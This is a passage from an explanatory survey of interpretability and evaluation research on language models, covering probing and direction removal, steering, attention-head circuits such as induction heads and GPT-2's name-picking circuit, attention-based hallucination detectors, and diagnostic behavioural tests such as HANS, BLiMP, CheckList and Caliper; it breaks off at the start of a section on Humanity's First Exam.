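To find out whether a model uses a property, we can remove it from the hidden states and see whether the output gets worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's hidden states and measured the effect on predicting words. How well a probe could find a property did not correlate with how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

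The simplest kind of removal uses the direction that a linear probe has learned. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new hidden state is

h′ = h − (h · w) w

For example, if a hidden state is h = (2, 1) and the probe's weight vector is w = (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 2. Removing the component of h along w gives h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of h′ and w is 0, as it is for every hidden state after this step, so this probe can no longer distinguish one hidden state from another.

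After a probe's direction is removed, a new probe may still find the property using a different direction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that removing a probe's direction lowered accuracy more than removing any of 200 control directions, so the direction mattered, but in some cases the property was still there afterwards. Removal methods can repeatedly train a new probe on what remains and remove its direction too, but each repetition further damages the hidden states.

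The main criticism of removal experiments is that they can delete other information too, because a direction rarely carries only one property. If sentences with plural subjects tend to be longer in the probe's training data, the direction for plural may also encode length, and removing it then deletes some information about both. If the model gets worse, we don't know which of them it needed. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a model which performs as well as before doesn't need the property, but that a drop in performance doesn't show that it does. The first conclusion holds only if the removal was complete.

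Another kind of test changes the value of a property instead of deleting it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) alters what the hidden states encode about relative clauses and checks whether this changes the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. This tests a more specific prediction than "the model will get worse", though the altered direction can still carry other information.

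Another safeguard is to test tasks that shouldn't depend on the property. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both text and images. They removed the direction that separates text from images while the model answered text-only questions. Accuracy fell by 27.6 percentage points on following directions through a described space, but rose by 5.6 points on logical expressions. Removing any of 101 random directions had no comparable effect. Removing the text-image direction from LLaMA-7B, a similar model trained only on text, lowered accuracy on the spatial task by 2 points. This is good evidence that Chameleon uses the direction for spatial reasoning, because general damage would also have lowered accuracy on the logic questions.

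BAGEL and Janus-Pro, which can both understand and generate images, gave a different result. They process images along a separate path for each task. A probe could find spatial information in the understanding path, but Zhang and colleagues found that none of the directions or combinations of directions they tried there affected spatial tasks specifically. Removing the direction that separates text from images damaged the models broadly, because that direction overlaps with the largest components of the hidden states. In the generation path, removing a single direction did mainly affect spatial tasks.

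### Properties that become readable before they have an effect

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared when in training a probe can first read a property with when that property starts to affect the model's output. The study tested six Pythia models (GPT-style models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters) on four families of simple tasks built from templates, at eight points in training from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

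In every model, the probes could recover the correct answer almost perfectly from step 1,000 on, with an AUROC of at least 0.990. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answer scores started at 0.524, barely better than guessing, and passed 0.9 only at the last of the eight points.

Xun then tried to steer the models, which means adding a direction to a hidden state to push the output a certain way:

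h′ = h + λw

Here w is the probe's direction and λ sets the steering strength. For 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, steering along w had an effect no different from that of random directions of the same length. In four of the others, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering towards the right answer made the model worse. It helped significantly only once, in the largest model at step 8,000, and the benefit was gone by step 16,000. With a threshold of two standard deviations, about two of 48 tests would look significant by chance, so the five exceptions are weak evidence of any pattern.

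A model has learned very little by step 1,000, so a nearly perfect probe at that point is probably picking up something simple about the prompt, which makes the gap between reading and steering less surprising. Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that hidden states contain the information in the prompt whether or not the model can use it. The steering test was also not very sensitive in the larger models. The largest effect anywhere in the study was 0.016, while the noise in the two largest models was about 0.03. Xun repeated the study on two OLMo-2 models and found a weaker version of the same pattern.

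### Why a good probe can be a poor lever

When steering along a probe's direction fails, the model may still use the property, for example because later layers undo the change. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering a single layer changed the hidden states there, but the effect disappeared a few layers later and the model's behaviour did not change. Steering a range of layers produced an effect that lasted to the output. Xun steered at only one layer.

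The probe's direction may also be the wrong one to push the hidden state along. Suppose positive reviews have values 1 higher than negative ones in two entries of the hidden state, but the second entry also varies more for unrelated reasons, with a variance of 4 compared with 1 for the first. The best linear detector divides each difference by the variance, which gives the direction (1, 0.25), with less weight on the noisier entry. But to turn a negative review's hidden state into a typical positive one, we need to add (1, 1).

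*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested a range of truthfulness and sentiment directions between these two kinds. The best direction for detecting a property differed from the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property. Steering worked better with directions closer to the plain difference between averages.

Sometimes no known direction has the intended effect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. A probe could predict, before the model answered, whether the answer would be correct. The author tried seven ways of choosing a direction to add to the hidden states, including the probe's weights, the difference between averages and three trained adapters. Adding these directions changed the output, but none consistently improved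 the model's accuracy. The probe may have detected signs that a question was easy, and adding those signs to the hidden state wouldn't make a hard question easier.

### When the hidden state and the answer disagree

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked language models yes-or-no questions about cause and effect in which the evidence contradicts common sense, such as a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe only on questions whose answers agree with common sense, then tested it on 80 whose answers don't. Across eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe gave the answer that the evidence supports at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 30 to 36 points lower than those trained on the real labels.

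Ding and Zhang ran three experiments on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters to see whether it uses what the probe finds.

They measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed when they swapped cause and effect in a question. Removing the directions that distinguish such pairs of questions reduced this change by 96.3%, whereas removing a random direction had almost no effect. They conclude that the model uses the causal direction. But they had derived the removed directions from everything that differs between paired questions, including word order. LEACE, an established method for erasing all linearly readable information about a label, reduced the change by only 21.6%, so most of the 96.3% reduction may come from deleting other information.

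Changing the strength of the causal direction while leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged shifted accuracy by at most 2.5 points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

The last experiment used 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly. Replacing the whole hidden state at layer 27 with one from a similar common-sense question corrected 57% of the answers. However, the model has only 28 layers, so the copied state may already have contained the other question's "yes" or "no". The experiment shows that the state at this layer affects the answer, but not that the causal information in it does.

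The most informative result, which needed no intervention, is that the same model scored 0.988 when it had to choose between two causal directions, A and B, but only 0.263 on the ordinary yes-or-no question. It can evidently use the information for one kind of question and fail to use it for another. A probe can also fail where the model succeeds. In a test with a larger Qwen model, the probe was right only 8.3% of the time on a type of question missing from its training data, while the model answered all of them correctly. Ding and Zhang caution that their original causal label partly overlaps with the format of the question.

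### Decodable, easily decodable or used

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still consider it important to ask what we can conclude from finding information in a network. The experiments above suggest three claims of increasing strength, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim about a property | Evidence that supports it |
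|---|---|
| It is decodable | A probe predicts it better than chance on new examples |
| It is easily decodable | A simple probe with high selectivity, or a short description, does better than it would on an untrained network or on words without context |
| The model uses it for a task | Changing it changes the output in the expected way, while equally large changes in other directions don't, and unrelated tasks are mostly unaffected |

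Most findings about BERT's grammar support the claim in the middle row. For example, Hewitt and Manning found that their simple probe did much better on a trained layer than on an untrained one, but they did not test whether changing the tree in the hidden states would change the models' predictions. The experiment on Chameleon-7B comes closest of those in this section to meeting the standard in the last row, because it compared the direction with random ones and included a task that should not need the direction.

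## When do attention patterns help explain current language models?

Attention maps have been most useful when researchers also examined what an attention head adds to the hidden states and how changing the head affects the output. With all three kinds of evidence, they have worked out how small models repeat a phrase from earlier in a text and how GPT-2 picks the right name to complete a sentence. The most complete explanations are still of small or old models, though researchers have begun to apply similar methods to commercial chat models.

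### Where a head attends and what it writes

An attention head selects positions and copies something from them, and its map shows only the selection. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, describe each of these steps with a single matrix, using a notation based on earlier work by Elhage and colleagues. Let h_q be the hidden state at the position that attends and h_k the hidden state at the position it attends to. Leaving out the fixed bias terms, the two steps are

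attention score = h_q W_QK h_kᵀ / √d, where W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ

information written = α h_k W_OV, where W_OV = W_V W_O

The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V produce the queries, keys and values, and W_O transforms the head's output. The attention weight is α. The query-key matrix W_QK determines where the head attends, and the value-output matrix W_OV determines what it copies.

The two matrices share no parameters, so heads with identical attention maps can have opposite effects. Suppose two heads both attend to "Mary" with a weight of 0.9. If the first head's W_OV turns "Mary" into a vector that makes "Mary" more likely as the next word, and the second head's W_OV is the negative of that matrix, the second head makes "Mary" less likely. GPT-2 has some heads that make the word they attend to more likely and others that make it less likely.

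### Induction heads

Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a language model is likely to continue with "sat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain this by a pair of heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it. At "sat", it records that the previous token was "cat".
2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer produces a query that matches this record, so it attends to "sat". This is the induction head.
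3. The induction head copies "sat", which makes the model more likely to output it next.

The induction head's map would show a line from the second "cat" to "sat", which could be mistaken for a link between a subject and its verb. To rule out such readings, Olsson and colleagues used random sequences of tokens, repeated once. They call a head an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and also makes that token more likely. An attention map can show the first property, but testing the second requires the head's output.

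Neither property shows how much a model depends on these heads. Olsson and colleagues tested this by removing the induction heads from small models that had only attention layers and measuring the effect on in-context learning, which they define as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Almost all of this advantage disappeared.

In ordinary models with at least two layers, the advantage grew abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, just as induction heads appeared. (An advantage of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times the probability.) One-layer models developed neither the heads nor much of the advantage, as expected if the mechanism needs two layers. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the previous token's key, which makes the first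 of the two heads unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models developed the advantage too.

The mechanism also explains some errors. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Models got worse at predicting "Potter" there once they had induction heads, because they predicted "Dursley" again.

The evidence for large models is weaker because Olsson and colleagues did not remove any heads from them. They found that induction heads and in-context learning appeared at about the same time, but they had as few as 15 snapshots of training. Another change, such as a general ability to combine the work of several layers, could have produced both.

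### How GPT-2 picks the right name

Wang and colleagues studied sentences that name two people, repeat one name and stop just before the other is due, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The smallest GPT-2 model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The researchers worked backwards from the output to find the attention heads responsible.

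They used an intervention called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. Then they took one head's output from the second run and inserted it into the first, but only along paths that reach the prediction without passing through another head. If the model's preference for "Mary" drops, that head directly supports the right answer. Replacing the output of any of three heads in the last layers caused a large drop, and doing the same for two others caused a large increase.

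They looked at attention maps only after they had found these heads. The table shows what each step contributed.

| Question | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Which heads directly support "Mary"? | Intervention | Three heads, called name movers |
| Where do the name movers attend? | Attention map | Average weight of 0.59 on the right name |
| What do they write? | Value-output matrix | The name they attend to, in over 95% of tests |
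| Which heads affect their queries? | Intervention | Four earlier heads |
| Where do those heads attend? | Attention map | The second "John" |

The researchers found the rest of the circuit in the same way. Some heads attend from the second "John" to the first and produce a signal that the name is a repeat. The four earlier heads in the table carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it changes the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John" and copy "Mary" instead.

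The two heads that work against the right answer also attend to names, but they make those names less likely. From an attention map alone, they would seem to have the same function as the name movers. The circuit also includes induction heads, whose main role here is to signal that "John" has already occurred. So knowing what a head usually does is not enough to tell what it does in a particular task.

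When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, other heads that normally contribute little took over. The removal experiments on BERT may have missed important heads for the same reason.

The complete circuit has 26 heads, but it does not fully explain how GPT-2 does the task. It failed the hardest of the researchers' own tests. They also did not investigate what the feed-forward blocks contribute, although GPT-2 could not do the task when they disabled all of those blocks after the first layer. They used only 15 sentence templates.

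This circuit is now so well known that it makes a poor test for AI agents that search for circuits, because an agent that names the right heads may have remembered them from its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit and lists heads "reported for GPT-2-small" in earlier work. GPT-5 credits that work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley.

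### Why a head attends where it does

In a model with an induction head, an attention map shows that the second "cat" attends to "sat", but it does not show what in the two hidden states caused the match. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tried to identify such causes in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions called features. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as first names.

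If the hidden state at the attending position is a sum of features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the one at the other position is a sum of features gⱼ with strengths bⱼ, then apart from scaling, bias terms and whatever the features leave out,

attention score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢ W_QK gⱼᵀ)

Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score, so the researchers could list the most important pairs.

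Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attention heads responsible seemed to attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the calculation of these heads' attention scores. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

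They had to do this in roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they prevented the other heads from changing their attention in response, they needed fewer than half as many heads. This suggests that Haiku, like GPT-2, has heads that compensate for each other.

In another example, they asked Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow. They found one set of heads that attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another that does so when they don't. They had expected Haiku to recall the colour of bananas first and then compare it with the colour in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The attention pattern is informative here because whether these heads attend to "banana" depends on whether the statement is true.

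The method explains attention scores better than it explains attention weights. A position with a high score can still get a small weight if another position scores higher, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features behind such competition. They also could not fully trace how Haiku recognises a correct answer in a multiple-choice question, because the features did not capture enough of the hidden states.

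Other researchers have approached the same problem differently. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for small groups of directions in which queries and keys must align to produce a high attention score. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) first trains a model to attend to fewer positions, then explains the remaining links by their features. But explaining why a head attends to a word doesn't explain what it copies from that word. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) warns that the features that matter for a head's attention may not be the ones that matter for its output.

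### What attention maps show in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for examining an attention head's attention patterns across a wide range of texts and the features behind them. Their examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku range from heads that are easy to interpret to one that they only partly understand.

One head resembles an induction head but matches sounds instead of words. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". This attention pattern suggests that the head matches the vowel sound and then copies the line break, and the features confirm this.

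The maps of another head show that it does three unrelated things. It links the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776, links the parts of long words, and attends from one line break to an earlier one. Previous research had studied only the line breaks. Both the maps and the features suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues substituted different years into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

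A third head often links places, but its attention maps are confusing. Luger and colleagues suspected that the head picks out places that don't belong together, so they wrote 185 sentences that each placed five cities in one country, though one city was actually elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the misplaced city than to any of the other four.

In one text from the model's ordinary data, this head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a", which looks like noise. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries the median was 0.27, so the effect is usually weaker. The attention map showed which position the head attended to, but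 the word at that position didn't indicate what information was stored there.

### Raising attention to function words

If attention to certain words helps a model, giving them more attention might improve its predictions. Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested this in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, using articles, prepositions and punctuation, which may help models carry context across a sentence. They added a fixed number to the attention scores for these tokens before softmax, in every head and every layer. At the highest setting, average attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%.

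| Model | Random seeds | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | Up to 5.03 points worse |
| OPT 1.3B | 5 | Up to 2.82 points better at short distances and 1.53 points worse at longer ones |

For OPT, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but does not determine how well the model performs.

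The experiment has important limits. Two random seeds are too few to establish harm in the larger Llama model. The researchers checked for the increase in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, so it may have been smaller at the longer distances where they found no benefit. The increase was also modest. At the highest setting, they added 2 to each score they raised, which multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4 relative to tokens whose scores stay the same.

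Applying the same change to every head is an even bigger problem, because it could help a few heads and disrupt many others. Wang et al. and Kamath et al. changed specific heads in specific ways, and the output changed as they had predicted. Dangal and Shakya's result is evidence against using average attention to explain or improve a model, but we can infer little from it about individual heads.

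They also found that inserting commas between content words, roughly where a clause might end, hurt predictions less than inserting random words. They suggest that function words help through the information in their hidden states, not the attention they receive. But they inserted the random words at random places, so the commas' smaller effect may come partly from their placement.

Another experiment tested whether models could recall the right name from several similar facts. With the target 80 tokens back, OPT ranked the right name above three others in 84% of trials, and the smaller Llama model did so in 58.5%. This fits the idea that models recall less when their attention falls off faster with distance, because attention fell off faster in the Llama model. Dangal and Shakya argue that the result contradicts this idea, but their better evidence is that both models did better at longer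 distances, where average attention was lower. However, changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts.

### Reading answers from BERT's maps

On simple tasks outside language, an attention map sometimes shows the answer. Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023), in *Opening the Black Box*, fine-tuned BERT on nested list operations such as

[FIRST 2 3 [MAX 1 5 6 1 2] 0 [MIN 1 0 2]]

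We can solve this by replacing each inner list with its result, which gives [FIRST 2 3 6 0 0], and then picking the first number, 2. In layer 6, the numbers tended to attend to the operator of their own list. In layer 10, the tokens that remain after the inner lists are solved received the most attention, with the "2" receiving more than any other. Ballout and colleagues found similar patterns in many other examples and concluded that BERT solves the task step by step, much as a person would.

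They also used the maps to make predictions. The maps looked clearer in layer 10 than in layer 12, so they expected fine-tuning only layer 10 to work better than fine-tuning only layer 12. It did, with 86.1% accuracy compared with 80.8%, but they did not try any other single layer. They also expected BERT to handle longer lists than it had seen in training, but its accuracy fell from 99.9% to 52.5% on the longest ones. That is far better than the 10% it would get by guessing, but well below what we would expect from a model that had learned the step-by-step method perfectly.

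The task suits attention maps unusually well. Ballout and colleagues replaced addition and medians with simpler operations, so the answer was always one of the numbers in the input and a head could attend to it. They don't report how often the maps showed the right answer, and they didn't change the attention to see whether the model's answer changed. Heads may also attend to the answer after other parts of the model have found it.

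A second task shows that a map can miss some of what a model has learned. BERT learned to identify the winner of a game of noughts and crosses with 100% accuracy. The maps highlighted the winning squares when they formed a row, but not when they formed a column or a diagonal. To reach that accuracy, BERT must have recognised those lines too, but the maps did not show how.

### Detecting hallucinations from attention

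Some detectors use attention to flag hallucinations, which are false or invented statements in a model's output. These detectors only need to distinguish true answers from false ones, not explain how the model works. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) analysed detectors that summarise each attention map by its singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions.

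They prove that these detectors can't tell an attention map from its transpose, which swaps the rows and columns. With two tokens, for example, the singular values are 1 and 0 whether the second token attends to the first or the reverse. This limitation matters more for BERT than for GPT-style models, where the mask already rules out attention to later tokens.

The detectors also ignore the value vectors. If a head attends to the right passage but copies the wrong information from it, its attention map may look normal.

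The detectors can also appear better than they are. On HaluEval, a set of true and false answers, answer length alone separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.96, and many attention measures depend on length. When Dahlem and colleagues controlled for length, their best attention measures scored between 0.62 and 0.84. These scores show a real signal, but the researchers used the correct labels to decide whether a high or a low value should count as a warning. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, all the methods they tested scored close to chance.

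The signal also reversed between datasets. Attention tended to be concentrated on a few tokens for false answers in HaluEval, but spread too widely for false answers to medical questions. A detector therefore needs labelled examples from the setting where people will use it. The models in this study read answers supplied by the datasets, so the results may not hold for text a model writes itself.

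### When an attention map is good evidence

For a detector, accuracy on new examples is enough. An attention map is good evidence of how a model works if several further conditions hold:

- **Researchers found the head by some other method.** With hundreds of heads to choose from, some maps will look meaningful by chance. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) first identified four heads without using their maps, in a model that had to recall a codeword. They turned out to give the codeword's position 42 to 95 times as much attention as other positions. A comparison head gave it about 10 times as much, so a strong preference for the right word is not enough on its own.
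- **The position still represents its word.** This is most likely in the early layers. In later layers, researchers need to check what the hidden state contains, as in the case of "Ivory" and "a".
- **The head's output fits the explanation.** A head that attends to "Mary" may make "Mary" more likely or less likely.
- **The pattern holds on inputs that separate rival explanations.** Repeated random tokens, for example, distinguish an induction head from one that links subjects to verbs.
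- **Changing the head changes the output as predicted.** The change should target that head's role, and researchers should check whether other heads compensate.

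## What do purpose-built behavioural tests reveal?

Researchers can test which of two rules fits a model's behaviour by choosing inputs for which the rules give different answers. These diagnostic tests need no access to attention weights or hidden states. They have revealed shortcuts that did not show up in ordinary test scores, but a badly built test can make a model look worse than it is.

### Why ordinary test scores aren't enough

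In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by using a shortcut and answering "yes" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted how often this shortcut works in MNLI, a collection with about 393,000 training pairs. Where it applies, it gives the right answer for 2,158 pairs (89%) and the wrong one for 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn to answer "contradiction" in those cases, which would leave only 128 pairs as evidence against the shortcut. If the test set resembles the training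 set, a model that relies on the shortcut loses very little accuracy.

An attention map doesn't show which of the two rules a model follows either. Kovaleva and colleagues found that BERT's performance on a similar task depended on two heads that gave high weights to words appearing in both sentences. Both rules could produce the same map, because a model has to match "actor" in one sentence with "actor" in the other whether it then compares the word's roles or only checks that the word is there.

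A rule that infers entailment from word overlap gives the wrong answer for the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the hypothesis doesn't follow.

### HANS

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 pairs from templates and called the collection HANS. In half of the pairs a shortcut gives the right answer, and in the other half it gives the wrong one. They tested three shortcuts:

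- **Lexical overlap:** a premise implies any sentence made from its words.
- **Subsequence:** a premise implies any unbroken string of its words.
- **Constituent:** a premise implies any complete phrase or clause inside it.

After fine-tuning on MNLI, the base version of BERT scored 84% on the ordinary test. The table shows its accuracy on HANS, where guessing would give 50%.

| Shortcut | Pair in which it misleads | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
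|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

The scores in the last column are informative because they are far below the 50% or so that a model would get by guessing. A model that followed the shortcuts would score close to zero. McCoy and colleagues also chose nouns and verbs that could plausibly go together in any order, so BERT could not use plausibility to find the answer.

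The sentences are harder than those in MNLI, but this doesn't explain the pattern. Crowd workers got 76% right and three linguists got 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) or not (77%), so their errors did not come from the shortcuts.

"Answer yes if all the words overlap" only approximates BERT's behaviour. BERT was right 39% of the time on pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", but never when the hypothesis swapped subject and object. It probably had the information it needed for the swapped sentences, because Yoav Goldberg had found that the same version of BERT was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires identifying the subject. McCoy and colleagues think training on MNLI did too little to make the model use this information for inference.

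Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, did better but showed the same imbalance. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), one set-up of the model scored 98.9% on HANS examples where the shortcuts work and 42.3% on those where they fail.

Models can also partly solve ordinary inference tests without some of the words that matter. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed all nouns from MNLI questions and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained. GPT-4o kept 56%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. On ANLI, which people wrote to fool models, the three kept only 23% to 26%. Some of the remaining MNLI performance may be legitimate, since verbs and other words can be enough to show that two sentences conflict.

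### Tests from experiments on people

BERT's failures on HANS may come from fine-tuning on MNLI. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) avoided this problem by testing BERT on its original task of predicting missing words. The sentences came from psycholinguistic experiments that had measured the N400, a brain response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word and is stronger for unexpected words. Ettinger chose experiments in which the N400 did not reflect a distinction that people make when they have time to think, and tested whether BERT's predictions would also fail to reflect it.

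One set of 34 items required common sense. In one item, Pablo wants to cut lumber for shelves and asks to borrow something from his neighbour. People expect a word like "saw", but BERT large predicted "car", "house" and "room". Across the set, its top prediction matched the expected word in 35% of items. This fell to 17% when Ettinger shuffled the words of the first sentence, so BERT made some use of their order.

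Another set of 88 items swapped who did what to whom. For example, "served" fits "which customer the waitress had" better than "which waitress the customer had". BERT large gave the verb a higher probability in the version it fits better 86% of the time, but by more than 0.01 in only 43% of cases.

The third set tested negation. BERT preferred the correct word in every affirmative sentence, such as "bird" over "tree" in "A robin is a ...". It still preferred "bird" in "A robin is not a ...", and it got all the other negative sentences wrong in the same way.

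The well-known 0% score rests on sentences about only 18 things, such as robins and hammers. It also records only which of two words BERT rated more likely, so it would still be 0% if "not" had made "bird" much less likely, as long as "bird" stayed more likely than "tree". BERT also learned to predict likely words rather than true statements, and people rarely have a reason to write that a robin is not a tree. On a small set of more natural sentences, BERT large gave a higher probability to the true ending for all the negative ones, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ...", and for 75% of the affirmative ones. Ettinger suspects that BERT's training data contained more sentences like these.

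### Minimal pairs and changed inputs

Two collections from 2020 made such tests more systematic. *BLiMP*, by Warstadt and colleagues, contains thousands of minimal pairs, in which two sentences differ by as little as one word and only one is grammatical. For example, a model should give "The girls near the car laugh" a higher probability than "The girls near the car laughs". Because the rest of the sentence is the same, rare words or sentence length can't explain a difference in probability. A model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, "car", will choose the wrong sentence.

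*CheckList*, by Ribeiro and colleagues, borrowed ideas from software testing and distinguished three types of test. For a model that classifies film reviews, they would look like this:

| Type of test | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The film was not good." | Negative |
| Invariance | Change the name of the cinema | Same answer |
| Directional expectation | Add "I hated the ending." | Not more positive than before |

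The second and third types test how the model's answer changes when the text is edited, so they can reveal inconsistent behaviour on texts that nobody has labelled.

Researchers still use minimal pairs to test negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, inserted "not" or a similar expression into questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any answer but "Madrid" would count as a change. Gemma 3 27B repeated its original answer in 37% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%, GPT-5.6 Luna in 52% and Llama 3.1 8B in 71%. The models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. When they changed their answers, they nearly always chose something of the right kind, such as another city.

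Like Ettinger's sentences about robins, these questions are worded unnaturally, which weakens the results. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might reasonably treat the question as a user's mistake. Yoon and colleagues removed ungrammatical and ambiguous questions, but this doesn't filter out well-formed questions that nobody would ask.

### Caliper

*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) uses an invariance test to find out whether models reason about cause and effect or rely on familiar associations, such as the one between smoking and cancer. Most of the analysis uses CLadder, a set of questions that include the relevant probabilities. In one, the probability that an alarm rings is 42% for people who don't drink coffee and 66% for people who do, and the model has to say whether coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring.

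Caliper replaces variable names with placeholders such as X₁ and X₂ but keeps the numbers and the question. The correct answer stays the same, so a model that works from the numbers should do equally well. The table gives average accuracy for nine large open-weight models. The last column is for DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Questions | Original (%) | Placeholders (%) | Drop (points) | DeepSeek-R1's drop (points) |
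|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, effects of interventions | 64.2 | 57.5 | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| CRASS, "what if" questions | 91.6 | 62.0 | 29.6 | 15.7 |
| e-CARE, everyday causes and effects | 81.1 | 63.0 | 18.1 | 15.1 |

Further tests on five smaller models fit the idea that they rely on familiar associations. On CLadder, replacing words with placeholders lowered accuracy by 21 points for questions about vaccines and 12 for questions about smoking, but raised it by 9 for questions about water. The same change made no difference on average for questions with made-up words, which have no familiar associations to lose.

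The CLadder results are more convincing than the larger drops on CRASS and e-CARE. Those two benchmarks don't provide probabilities, so a model needs to know something about the things in the question. But Yu and Zhou replaced every noun. If "The match fell into the petrol" becomes "The X₁ fell into the X₂", even a perfect reasoner can't tell that a fire is likely.

The replacements also damaged some of the CLadder questions. In the coffee example, Caliper replaced "drinking" but not "drink", so the evidence was still about people who "drink coffee" while the question was about "X₂ coffee". Yu and Zhou acknowledge that some phrases became slightly ungrammatical, but argue that this can't be the main cause of the drop because its size depends so much on the topic and question type.

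Most of the models also had to answer without writing any reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's smaller drops suggest that reasoning helps, although about 20% of its responses contained no usable answer. Yu and Zhou tested no closed commercial models. Their results are good evidence that familiar words affect a model's immediate answers, but they don't show how well current models can reason about causes when allowed to write out their reasoning.

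### Humanity's First Exam

A model that knows the right rule should apply it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

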